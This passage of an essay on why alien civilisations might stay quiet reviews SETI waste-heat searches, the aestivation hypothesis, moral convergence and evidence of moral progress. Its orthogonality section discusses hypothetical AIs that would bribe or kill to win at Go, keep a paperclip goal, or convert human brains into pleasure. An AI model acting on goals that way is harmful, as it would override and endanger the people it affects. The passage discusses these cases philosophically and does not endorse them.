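Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, support the comparison with evidence from human history, which has had countless city-states but, by their count, no more than two dozen empires. But empires absorbed many of those city-states, so their number is a poor guide to their prospects. Venice was a successful republic for about 1,100 years, until Napoleon's army ended it in 1797. A civilisation that perfects itself at home rather than expanding depends on its neighbours doing the same, or on its ability to keep them out.

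Other writers expect demand for energy to level off. *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (Kopparapu et al., 2024) projects that humanity's energy needs will stay several orders of magnitude below even Type I, despite substantial population growth. A passage quoted by Centauri Dreams adds that it is hard to think of a use for so much power, since even giant physics experiments and fast starships might not require it. Such a civilisation would be hard to notice, because an eight-metre space telescope would need several hundred hours to detect solar panels covering 23 per cent of an Earth-like planet's land. But the energy projections are estimates of what people need, and people often want more, such as air travel and data centres, which nobody in 1800 would have listed as needs.

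Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, suggests that technology levels off, with no further leap as large as harnessing electricity. Civilisations would then stay modest because they had no choice, which would explain their silence even if they exercised no restraint.

### Do selfish wants run out?

One version of the argument about wanting less concerns individuals. A second house is worth less to its owner than the first, and a tenth is mostly a burden. If self-interested wants fade like this as people get richer, but the wish to do good does not, we would expect a very rich civilisation to spend most of its wealth on doing good.

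In a simple model, a richer person gives away a larger share of her wealth only if her selfish wants fade faster than her altruistic ones. Suppose a woman gets satisfaction $a\ln c$ from spending $c$ on herself and $bg$ from giving away $g$. She spends on herself until $c = a/b$ and gives away the rest. If $a/b$ is £1 million, she gives away half of a £2 million fortune and 99.9 per cent of a £1 billion one. But if her satisfaction from giving also fades, as $b\ln g$, she keeps the same share, $a/(a+b)$, however rich she becomes.

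The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse reply that some selfish wants never fade. The desire for status is a likely example, because someone who wants the largest yacht in the harbour needs a new one whenever a neighbour buys a larger one. The wish to live as long as possible is another, since every extra year uses more energy. Billionaires provide some evidence for this view, since most have given away only a small part of their wealth even though they could meet all their ordinary needs many times over.

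Even if selfishness does fade, altruism need not lead to restraint. A person can live comfortably on a single planet, but someone who wants there to be as many happy beings as possible could use every star in the Galaxy. Satiation might therefore remove the modest wants and leave people acting on the limitless ones. Such a civilisation wouldn't stay at home, though whether its expansion would be bad depends on what the altruists want.

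### Patience can look like restraint

A civilisation that does nothing visible may be saving its energy until computing requires less of it. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer. Erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ takes at least $kT\ln 2$ of energy, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, so this minimum falls as the universe cools. Space is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and in the very distant future it should cool to around $10^{-30}$ degrees above it. A civilisation that saved its energy until then could in principle do about $10^{30}$ times as much computing with it.

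Before going quiet, the sleepers in this story took control of a large volume of space, settled their internal disputes and made sure they could hold their territory against rivals. From a distance they would look like Ćirković's contented city-states, but they would want as much as is physically possible.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found a flaw in the physics. The argument assumes that a computer can get rid of its waste only by heating the cosmic background. The universe today is full of other systems that can absorb that waste just as well, and waiting doesn't make disposal more efficient, so there is no need to sleep. Stars also radiate energy constantly, so a civilisation saving fuel for the far future would want to put them out or collect their light. Either activity would make it conspicuous.

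The hypothesis may well be false, then, but it still shows why nobody can infer a civilisation's values from its inactivity.

### What astronomers have looked for

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that a civilisation could surround a star with a swarm of solar collectors, and that the swarm would be detectable from afar. It would dim the star's visible light and give off the used energy as heat, which telescopes can pick up as infrared. Astronomers can search for this "waste heat" without guessing whether aliens want to talk to us.

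Astronomers have searched whole galaxies for signs of civilisations that capture starlight on a large scale. *Placing a limit on star-fed Kardashev type III civilisations* (Annis, 1999) checked 137 galaxies for any that were dimmer than expected from their size and the motion of their stars, and found none. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith et al., 2015) examined about 100,000 galaxies with WISE, an infrared space telescope, and found some that were oddly bright but no convincing sign of engineering. Ordinary dust also glows in the infrared, so this survey could rule out only civilisations that use more than about 50 to 80 per cent of a galaxy's starlight.

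Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) set much tighter limits on 19,617 nearby galaxies in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*. When a search of $N$ galaxies finds nothing, the true share of inhabited ones is at most about $3/N$, with 95 per cent confidence. So at most one nearby galaxy in about 6,200 turns 21 per cent or more of a Milky Way's worth of starlight into heat at around room temperature. However, to avoid confusion with dusty galaxies and feeding black holes, Huang and colleagues left out every galaxy with similar colours, which might have excluded galaxies full of solar collectors too.

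Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) included such galaxies in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*. They modelled the stars, dust and black hole of each of 129 galaxies in 24 bands of light, and added fake waste heat to test whether their method could recover it. They could detect a civilisation using 4 or 5 per cent of the starlight in an old, quiet galaxy, or about 20 per cent in a spiral like ours. They found none, and concluded with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies contain a civilisation that uses a quarter of its galaxy's starlight.

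Project Hephaistos has looked for the same thing around single stars. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, searched about five million stars in our Galaxy and found a handful of red dwarfs with unexplained infrared light. Most of these candidates are now in doubt. Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, found strong signs that candidates B and C merely lie in front of distant galaxies, and weaker signs for several more. Candidate D still appeared uncontaminated. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, then observed D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope and found a background galaxy almost exactly behind each.

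These searches provide strong evidence against galaxies where civilisations harvest most of the starlight, but almost none against civilisations that harvest much less. A civilisation that used 4 per cent of a large galaxy's light would have the power of several billion Suns and might still go undetected. Curtis and colleagues estimate that an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy next to ours, could confidently detect humanity by their method only after we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within about 16 to 33 light years.

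### Why restraint would have to be universal

Suppose the Galaxy has had 1,000 civilisations able to cross it, and each had a 99 per cent chance of choosing not to. The chance that all of them chose not to is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. For an even chance that none crossed the Galaxy, each would need a 99.93 per cent chance of restraint.

Wright and colleagues use the term "monocultural fallacy" for the mistake of treating a species as if it had a single character. Restraint has to hold for every species, and for every colony and period of a species' history. Colonies hundreds of light years apart can't hold a conversation within a lifetime, so no government could control them, and restraint would have to survive in thousands of cultures as they drift apart. The galactic hegemony that Newman and Sagan imagined could get round this problem, but then the others would be quiet because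 the hegemony was stopping them.

Expansion can stop without universal restraint if colonising often fails. Haqq-Misra and Baum describe a model in which expansion works like water seeping through rock. Some colonies send out ships and others never do. If enough of them don't, expansion stops after a limited number of worlds, leaving clusters of settled stars with empty space between them. But this works only if the colonies that stay at home do so for good, because expansion resumes if they change their minds every few tens of thousands of years.

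### Other explanations of the silence

The silence is evidence for universal restraint only if restraint explains it better than the alternatives do. One alternative is that civilisations are short-lived, as Rahvar and Rouhani argued, and another is that no other civilisations exist.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from mishandling uncertainty. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying single best guesses, such as the chance that life begins on a suitable planet, but nobody knows that chance to within many powers of ten. Suppose there are 10 billion suitable planets, and the chance of a civilisation on each is equally likely to be one in ten or one in $10^{15}$. The average is 500 million civilisations, which makes the lack of any sign of them look astonishing, yet there is an even chance that we are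 alone. Using realistic ranges for all the factors, Sandberg and colleagues find that it wouldn't be surprising if we were alone in the Galaxy, or even in the observable universe.

Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, propose that expansionist civilisations exist but we can't see them yet. If one started a billion light years away and spread at 90 per cent of the speed of light, its first light would take a billion years to reach us, and its settlers would arrive only about 110 million years later. We would see no sign of it for 90 per cent of the time before they arrived, and faster settlers would give us even less warning.

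Hanson and colleagues' evidence for expansionist civilisations is that humans have appeared surprisingly early. The universe is about 14 billion years old, but many small stars will shine for trillions of years, so one might expect most advanced life to arise much later than we did. Their explanation is that expansionist civilisations will eventually fill the universe, and after that no newcomer can evolve under an empty sky like ours. But nobody knows whether small stars are good places for advanced life, and if they aren't, humans may not be early.

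It also depends on expansion being easy to see once its light arrives. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions this, arguing that machines could spread slowly and waste very little energy. Civilisations that light up whole galaxies would then be rare or absent, as the searches suggest, but less visible ones might still be expanding.

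## Does more knowledge lead to the same values?

The dangers of war and the limits to growth may make a civilisation more careful without changing what it wants. A more ambitious hope is that learning would change its values. On this view, a civilisation that kept thinking for a million years would discover what is good, just as it would discover the chemical elements, and would then act on it.

### From knowledge to action

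Humans slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. Suppose scientists proved that chickens suffer as much as dogs do. The discovery would end the slaughter only if four more things followed:

1. People correct a moral error as well as a factual one. For this they need either a moral truth to discover or a principle they already accept, such as that cruelty to dogs is wrong.
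2. Those who have corrected their errors agree with each other. This will happen only if they disagreed because of errors, and not because they had different basic values.
3. Those who agree want to act. Either moral beliefs must move people by themselves, or people must already want to do whatever is right.
4. They do act, in spite of habit, temptation and competitors who would gain by carrying on.

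If each step had an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the discovery would have only a 41 per cent chance of ending the slaughter.

The mathematician Olle Häggström lists three conditions under which knowledge would lead every sufficiently intelligent being to the same values: an objectively true morality exists, such beings can learn what it is, and knowing it compels them to act on it. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) calls this combination a "Tall Order" because philosophers dispute all three conditions. He doubts that they all hold, but he doesn't rule it out.

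### The case for convergence

Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reason widens the circle of those whose interests people consider. Evolution gave our ancestors concern for their relatives and for companions who returned favours, but they also had to justify themselves to each other. A hunter who demands the biggest share of the meat because he wants it will persuade nobody. If he says he did most of the work, he has to accept the same argument when somebody else has worked harder. Once people accept that their own interests don't count for more just because they are theirs, they find it hard to explain why their tribe's interests should count for more than another tribe's. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator, because people who step on can't tell in advance how far it will take them. Reasoning might widen the circle in the same way for any species that argues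 about how to divide things.

But consistency doesn't force anyone to care about everyone equally. An egoist can say that everybody should look after themselves, and apply this rule to others as well as himself. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought self-interest and universal benevolence both seemed rational, and despaired of showing which should take priority when they conflict.

Derek Parfit claimed in *On What Matters* (2011) that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He tried to show that three rival schools already support the same principles: the followers of Kant, those who look for rules that nobody could reasonably reject, and those who look for the rules with the best results. He also thought that non-religious ethics was a very young subject.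 If so, today's disagreements are weak evidence of what a million years of work might achieve.

Parfit's account of convergence leaves out act utilitarianism, the theory that each act should produce as much well-being as possible. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes this point in its review of *The Point of View of the Universe*, in which Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend the theory. In *Are We Climbing the Same Mountain?*, Crisp (2020) notes that philosophers have disagreed widely since their subject began. Parfit can reply that they have never argued under ideal conditions. But if he treats every lasting disagreement as a sign of distortion, no evidence could count against his view.

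Michael Smith tried to connect moral belief with motivation in *The Moral Problem* (1994). *Converging on values* (Hubin, 1999) explains that Smith distinguishes a motivating reason, which comes from what a person actually wants, from a normative reason, which depends on what she would want for herself if she were fully rational. For example, a thirsty hiker wants to drink from a stream she doesn't know is contaminated. A fully informed version of her would not want her to drink, so she has a normative reason not to. Smith held that a rational person who believes she has such a reason will be moved by it. He also expected all fully rational people to want the same things for anyone in a given situation, because he thought they would have corrected their false beliefs and made their desires fit together.

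Smith's theory would secure several links at once, but it depends on the expectation that fully rational people would agree, which other philosophers, such as David Sobel, doubt. A miser and a bon vivant may each know all the facts and have perfectly coherent desires, yet still want different things. Smith accepted that if fully rational people would not agree, there are no normative reasons of the kind he described.

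The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that all progress, moral as well as technical, comes from proposing explanations and correcting their errors. A society that forbids criticism protects its mistakes about justice along with its mistakes about machines and medicine, so it stagnates. A civilisation that keeps progressing over a very long time therefore needs values such as openness to dissent. Deutsch expects the morality of advanced aliens to differ from ours, but not to resemble that of the conquistadors.

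If Deutsch is right, a starship is evidence of good values. But the values that science requires mostly govern how its participants treat each other, so, like peace at home, they need not extend to outsiders. Even within a society, the link between technical progress and good values may be loose, since the Soviet Union launched the first satellite while it was imprisoning dissidents. Deutsch could fairly answer that the Soviet Union lasted only about seventy years. A deeper problem is that technical errors tend to reveal themselves, as when a rocket designed with the wrong equations crashes, but moral errors may not. A cruel farm, for example, can go on producing cheap meat.

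### What intelligence leaves open

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom argues that intelligence does not guarantee good values. According to his orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An artificial mind might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and extra intelligence would just make it better at counting. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as a very simple mind, which might have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

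The idea goes back to David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Believing that an umbrella will keep you dry makes you take it only if you want to stay dry. If Hume was right, no amount of knowledge produces a motive by itself.

Bostrom argues that the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs moved it to do. It might be extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Or its mind might contain nothing like a human belief or desire. He also borrows a character from Parfit, a man who cares about all his future pleasures and pains except those on Tuesdays. The man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning, which is what Bostrom means by intelligence.

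Moral realists have challenged Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. *The domain of orthogonality* argues that if moral truths motivate by themselves, they rule out a large share of the combinations of intelligence and goals that Bostrom allows. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* also argues from moral realism, which it considers about 85 per cent likely. But realism alone doesn't refute the thesis, since an intelligent agent might fail to grasp the moral truths, or grasp them and not care.

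The thesis is also only about what is possible, not what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people often move from the modest claim that intelligent minds could have terrible goals to the much stronger claim that they probably will. Bostrom contrasts artificial minds with evolved aliens, which he would expect to have motives connected with food, injury and offspring. A social species might also resent freeloaders and worry about its reputation. Evolved civilisations therefore probably start out more alike than possible minds in general. But Bostrom also lists loyalty to one's own group among the likely motives, and that could make them treat strangers worse.

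### Can a mind correct its own goals?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object that Bostrom's kind of intelligence is too narrow. They call it instrumental intelligence and contrast it with general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back and ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

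Müller and Cannon imagine a machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go, and which is clever enough to see that it could bribe its opponent or kill everybody. They ask why a machine that can think that far beyond the game couldn't also see that some things are more important than winning. Humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. Müller and Cannon conclude that orthogonality may hold for instrumental intelligence, but that extending it to general intelligence would require substantial new arguments.

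Häggström replies that the machine could consider such thoughts, but it would need a standard for judging them, and its only standard is its present goal. If a machine devoted to paperclips considered whether to preserve ecosystems instead, it would work out which aim leads to more paperclips, and would usually keep its goal. It might switch if a stronger being threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, but it would still be choosing the aim that leads to more paperclips. He admits that this reply is partly circular, because it assumes that fixed final goals of this kind are possible, and they might not be if his Tall Order were true.

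Häggström's reply works best for an agent with one clear goal, which evolved beings seldom have. Bostrom suggests that humans let their values drift partly because they don't know precisely what those values are. A woman who values both honesty and loyalty has to think when a friend asks her to lie for him, because neither value settles which matters more. Müller and Cannon are therefore probably right that reflection can change what people like her want, but this doesn't show that it would change everyone in the same direction.

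Reflection may also lead to more than one stable set of values. Häggström, developing a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, pictures an agent's goals as moving through a space of possible goals. They might be able to settle almost anywhere, as orthogonality suggests, only at the one true morality, or at a limited number of points. Rain falling on mountains collects in a few lakes, and which lake a drop reaches depends on which side of a ridge it lands. Civilisations might similarly settle into a few stable moralities, depending on where they began.

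### Did evolution put anyone near the truth?

Evolution strongly influenced the values humans started with. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants, which helps explain why nearly everyone now thinks parents should do so. Darwin wrote that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that evolution's influence on our values leaves moral realists with two bad options. If they say that this influence has nothing to do with moral truth, then trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We would need extraordinary luck to arrive. They can instead say that evolution favoured ancestors who perceived moral truths, but Street thinks this is bad science because a simpler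 explanation is available. Caring for children, for example, helped the children survive, whether or not there is any moral truth about it. Antirealists avoid the problem because they think value comes from our attitudes, however we came to have them.

There may still be moral truths, but the dilemma makes it harder to see how more thinking would lead a civilisation to them. If people test their moral beliefs mainly against other moral beliefs, they won't notice a bias that all those beliefs share. Intelligent bees and humans could each remove every inconsistency from their moral views and still disagree about whether it is right to kill their brothers.

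de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, answer that at least one moral principle escapes the problem. Evolution would hardly have favoured caring about strangers as much as about yourself, so they think that universal benevolence comes from reason. Humans can do advanced mathematics, which was no use to their ancestors either, because reasoning is a general ability. Self-interest, by contrast, has an obvious evolutionary explanation, so they trust it less, and they think this resolves Sidgwick's conflict in favour of impartiality. If they are right, any species that reasons could discover benevolence, whatever its ancestors were like. This is probably the best argument for expecting civilisations that have never met to share values.

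Aubé Beaudoin (2015), in *La réponse naturelle*, rejects this answer to Street as inadequate. Other critics object that benevolence means promoting everyone's good equally but doesn't settle what is good. The belief that suffering is bad looks at least as much a product of evolution as self-interest does. If evolution discredits both, there is little left for benevolence to promote. But if people can know directly that their own pain is bad, then perhaps a mother can know just as directly that her child matters more to her than a stranger's, and evolution doesn't discredit partiality either.

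Roger Crisp (2025) returned to the argument in an article of the same title, *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. He finds that utilitarian reasons stand up to evolutionary doubts better than egoistic ones. But he also takes account of disagreement among equally competent thinkers, and recommends a more sceptical and collaborative way of doing philosophy.

### Why a great deal of agreement may not be enough

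MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether future people will agree closely enough to make the future nearly as good as it could be. They think such a future is a narrow target. Convergence would achieve it only if it were widespread (including most people with power), accurate (on the right view) and motivating (so that people tried to bring about whatever that view recommends). *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a shorter account of the essay, calls such convergence "pretty unlikely".

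They don't think present agreement is a good reason for optimism. Nearly everyone favours health, wealth and freedom because these help with almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks satisfying desires is what matters can both support building hospitals. With far more advanced technology, the first might want to create minds in permanent, featureless bliss with hardly any desires, which the second could regard as close to worthless.

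*Convergence and Compromise* compares moral reflection to a long walk. Two people who start from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, whichever directions they take, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. A footnote gives a mathematical version in which moral views wander at random. The expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time, and is $\sqrt{2}$ times the expected distance of either from the start. If each view takes one random step a century, two views will typically be about 14 steps apart after 10,000 years and about 141 steps apart after a million.

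A reader called OscarD objected to the model's use of two dimensions, while accepting that the effect would hold in ten. Moorhouse agreed that he had picked two to suit the diagram. A more important assumption is that the walkers have no destination. Suppose that each century every view also moved one per cent of the way towards some fixed point. Two views would then typically stay about 10 steps apart, even after a million years. So even a very weak pull, if there is one, would stop people drifting apart indefinitely.

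OscarD suggested that a pull towards moral truth might come from the few people who look for it, who could gradually influence everyone else over many generations. Moorhouse replied that this works only if better moral views are also more persuasive, and that bad ones might spread more easily even among excellent reasoners. OscarD accepted that an idea can spread well without being true, but thought that people who sought the truth would still do some good unless false ideas had a systematic advantage. A pull towards the most persuasive views would produce agreement, but those views might not be true.

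#### If there are moral truths

If moral realism is true, there are correct moral views for people to converge on, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect these to seem alien to most people. If moral beliefs always motivate people to act on them, people may prefer not to learn the truth, much as someone might avoid a talk about charity for fear of being persuaded to give. If they don't, people may learn the truth and carry on as before, like those who agree that they should give more to charity but don't.

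People may not want to follow their wiser selves. The Forethought essay gives the example of buying your partner a birthday present. After very long reflection, you might conclude that your partner's interests matter no more than anyone else's and that you should spend the money differently. You would probably still buy the present now. Hearing the arguments might not help either, if following them took far more thought than you were capable of. The essay compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

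This argument is weaker over a million years than over a lifetime. A million years contains about 40,000 human generations, so no single generation has to make the whole change. People who would never accept a strange conclusion might accept a small change towards it, and their grandchildren might start from there. But gradual change can also lead people away from the truth, so the extra time helps only if something keeps moving them towards it.

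#### If there are none

Antirealism makes motivation easier to explain, because if what is good for you to pursue depends on what you would value after idealised reflection, you are more likely to care about it. But different people may reach different values through such reflection. They have to decide how much to trust their intuitions when these conflict with a simple principle, which arguments to find convincing, and how far they are willing to move from their present values. An antirealist can't easily say that one way of making these choices is objectively correct, since doubts about objective correctness are the usual reason for being an antirealist.

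Two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted as much happiness as possible, might still disagree about how to use a galaxy. They would have to settle what happiness is, which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. Parfit pointed out that satisfying a thirst, listening to music, solving a problem, reading a tragedy and knowing that your child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. So one utilitarian might want to fill the galaxy with something like musical rapture and the other with something like the joy of discovery. Forethought argues that the best experiences are probably worth far more per unit of resources than nearly all others, so each utilitarian might think the other had wasted most of the galaxy.

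Small chances of disagreement add up. If the two utilitarians had to settle 20 independent questions and had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each, they would agree on all 20 only 12 per cent of the time.

Some readers answered that after reflection they would want others to get what they want, especially people similar to the readers' present selves. A footnote to *Convergence and Compromise* compares this to a six-year-old's confidence that he and a classmate will be best friends forever. That seems too dismissive, because wanting others to get what they want is a value that people could keep even as their tastes diverged. People who kept it would have less need to agree about anything else.

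#### Humans, aliens and the height of the bar

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that enough reflection is more likely to produce either broad agreement among humans and aliens, or hardly any agreement at all, than agreement among humans alone, which many people expect. If the arguments for the true morality are much stronger than the arguments for other views, or if anyone who has a good experience can tell that it is good, this should influence aliens as well as humans. If no such influence exists, they think human nature is too vague to lead even humans to agree on such specific values.

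Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, calls the series to which the essay belongs one of the most important works on how present actions affect the far future. One criticism from readers is that the essay assumes people would find moral truths by reflecting. If people instead perceive these truths through a moral sense, as some philosophers have held, a civilisation that lacked or had lost that sense could reason brilliantly and still miss them.

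The conclusion also depends on a very high standard. The two utilitarians disagree about the best use of a galaxy, but they agree that torturing people for fun is wrong. A civilisation that had only that much in common with its neighbours might be tolerable to live near, even if it achieved only a small part of what was possible. MacAskill estimates that, given survival, the future will on average be about 5 to 10 per cent as good as it could be, and much of his optimism comes from the prospect of people with different moral views trading with each other. Limited agreement is easier to reach than the kind he and Moorhouse discuss, though people would still have to care enough to act on it.

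Full agreement would not bring restraint either if the true morality were an altruistic aim that could use every star. Häggström recalls a hypothetical case from Bostrom in which the true morality is to create as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligent being that acted on this would turn all the matter it could reach, including human brains, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Bostrom suggested sparing the Milky Way as a compromise and converting almost everything else. A civilisation that did this would know the true morality and act on it, but it might be no safer for its neighbours than a conqueror.

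### Knowledge and wisdom

Knowledge is about how things are and what would happen if you acted in a certain way. Wisdom also involves judging what is worth doing, noticing when you have been pursuing the wrong thing, and being able to stop. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle. The general understands more than the soldier, but she is still trying to win the war. She would need a further kind of judgement to see that the war wasn't worth fighting, and another ability to end it when her pride and career depended on victory.

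A civilisation can also store knowledge more easily than wisdom. An engineer can use an equation from a textbook without repeating the work of the person who discovered it, but she can read that anger leads to bad decisions and still lose her temper. Laws and customs can preserve some of what earlier generations learned about restraint, if later ones keep to them, and a species whose members lived for thousands of years might need to relearn less. But a million years of science could still leave a civilisation with enormous power and members who were each about as patient, honest and kind to strangers as people are now.

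## What past progress can and cannot show

Human history is the only long record we have of a technological species, and it contains some large moral changes. In 1800 much of the world allowed people to own slaves, no country was a democracy by modern standards, and rulers boasted of conquering their neighbours. Most people now think all of this was wrong. If opinion changed because people discovered a moral truth, a civilisation might keep improving for as long as it lasted. If it changed for some other reason, the improvement could stop or reverse when that reason went away.

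### Slavery, democracy and stated values

The decline of slavery is the clearest of these changes. *Tracking historical progress against slavery and forced labor* (Herre, Ortiz-Ospina and Roser, 2026) dates the end of large-scale forced labour in each country. It uses experts' ratings on a scale from 0, where the state accepts or organises widespread forced labour, to 4, where there is virtually none, and counts a 0 or a 1 as large-scale. By this measure, large-scale forced labour ended in the United States with the Civil War, in the Soviet Union in 1954 and in China in 1979. Almost 100 countries still had it at the end of the Second World War, 31 in 1975 and nine in 2024, according to Human Progress' *Almost all countries have ended large scale forced labor*.

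The cutoff is debatable, as Herre and colleagues acknowledge. China passes, for example, despite reports that its government forces Uyghurs to work. Schwarz and Allain (2020), in *Slavery is not a crime in almost half the countries*, also found that many states have never made it a crime to enslave someone. Walk Free's *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* puts the number of people in forced labour or forced marriage in 2021 at 49.6 million, or about one person in 160. That is 10 million more than its estimate five years earlier.

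Democracy has also spread, but it is now declining. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 36 democracies fifty years ago, 95 in 2016 and 87 at the end of 2025. The share of the world's people who live in one fell from 50 per cent in 2005 to 26 per cent in 2025. The average level of democracy across countries is back where it was in 1995. When countries are weighted by population, it is back to its 1978 level, because several of the most populous countries, including India and the United States, have become less democratic. Torture has become substantially worse in 33 countries over the past ten years.

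Since 1981, the World Values Survey has also asked people in many countries what they value. According to Forethought's summary of its main finding, people tend to move from traditional values, such as religious faith and deference to authority, towards secular ones as societies industrialise. As knowledge work then replaces factory work, they tend to move from "survival" values, which put security first, towards "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and wanting a say in decisions. People may partly be giving the answers they think respectable. Governments certainly do this, since most non-democracies now pretend to be democratic, which would have looked bizarre 200 years ago.

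### Has violence declined?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that war, murder and other violence have declined over history. The Harvard Gazette reported in 2015 that he had found a reversal in only one area, civil war. In December 2025 Pinker published the article "The Golden Age of Humanity? We're Living in It".

The evidence that murder has declined is fairly strong. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today, according to figures philosopher Michael Huemer cites in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016).

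Wars are harder to judge because a few of them cause most of the deaths. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, analysed the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, the number of deaths $x$ in a war follows a power law, with probability proportional to $x^{-1.53}$, so wars with over a million battle deaths are only about 3.4 times rarer than wars with over 100,000. When wars vary this much in size, long periods without a large one can occur purely by chance.

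From 1940 to 2003, a war with at least 26,625 battle deaths began about every 12.8 years, compared with every 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939. Political scientists call this lull the "long peace". To test whether chance could produce such a lull, Clauset simulated histories in which wars began on their actual dates but had sizes drawn at random from the whole record. About 62 per cent of these histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful. He calculated that the lull would have to continue for about a century after 2003 before we could confidently rule out chance.

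His test counts a lull anywhere in the 181 years, which makes it more likely that one will arise by chance. But even if we consider only the years from 1940, a constant rate of 24 large wars in 181 years would produce five or fewer in that period about 15 per cent of the time. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, in a chapter of *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), examined conflicts over the past two thousand years and also concluded that the risk has not been decreasing.

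Other statisticians do find a change. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) reports an estimate that wars became less deadly around 1950, though 1939 and 1965 are also likely dates. *Pi-Change* (2026) finds breaks at the two world wars and presents this as support for the long peace, but its method assumed from the start that 1914 and 1939 were likely dates. Clauset's results are consistent with some change, but not a dramatic one.

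Whether war appears to have declined also depends on the measure. Dividing deaths by world population nearly always makes war appear to decline, because the population has grown so much. Clauset objects that this method assumes a war in Yemen would be bloodier if Canada's population doubled. But estimating a person's chance of dying in a war does require dividing by population.

*Forecasting* (2020) summarises the sociologist Michael Mann's complaint that the long peace covers only Western Europe and North America, and leaves out the wars that countries such as the United States have fought elsewhere. Sagan and Newman's argument has the same gap, because it moves from peace among equals to respect for outsiders.

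Recent figures are worse. Uppsala University's database of armed conflicts, *UCDP* (2026), recorded 65 conflicts involving states in 2025, eight of them between states. Both numbers are the highest since its records began in 1946, and only two conflicts were between states in 2023. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, up from 187,000 the year before, according to OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026).

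The direction of the trend may even depend on when we start measuring. The blog post *Pinker is wrong and correct about human war and violence* argues that violence was low or moderate in deep prehistory, rose sharply once people settled in larger, more complex societies, and fell again as states became stronger. Someone living near the peak could have looked back over thousands of years and concluded that humanity was becoming steadily more violent.

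### The case for moral discovery

Huemer argues that people have become more liberal because liberalism is correct. By liberalism he means treating people as moral equals, respecting their dignity and opposing needless violence and coercion. He is answering sceptics who, like Street, suspect that evolution or culture gave us our moral beliefs regardless of whether they were true.

Huemer replies that neither genetic nor cultural change can explain the trend. Genes change too slowly. White Americans didn't turn against racial segregation after the 1960s because racists had fewer children. Culture can change fast enough, but we would still need to know why so many cultures changed in the same way. Huemer thinks it can't have been chance, because attitudes to slavery, war, torture and votes for women all moved in a liberal direction over centuries and in nearly every society.

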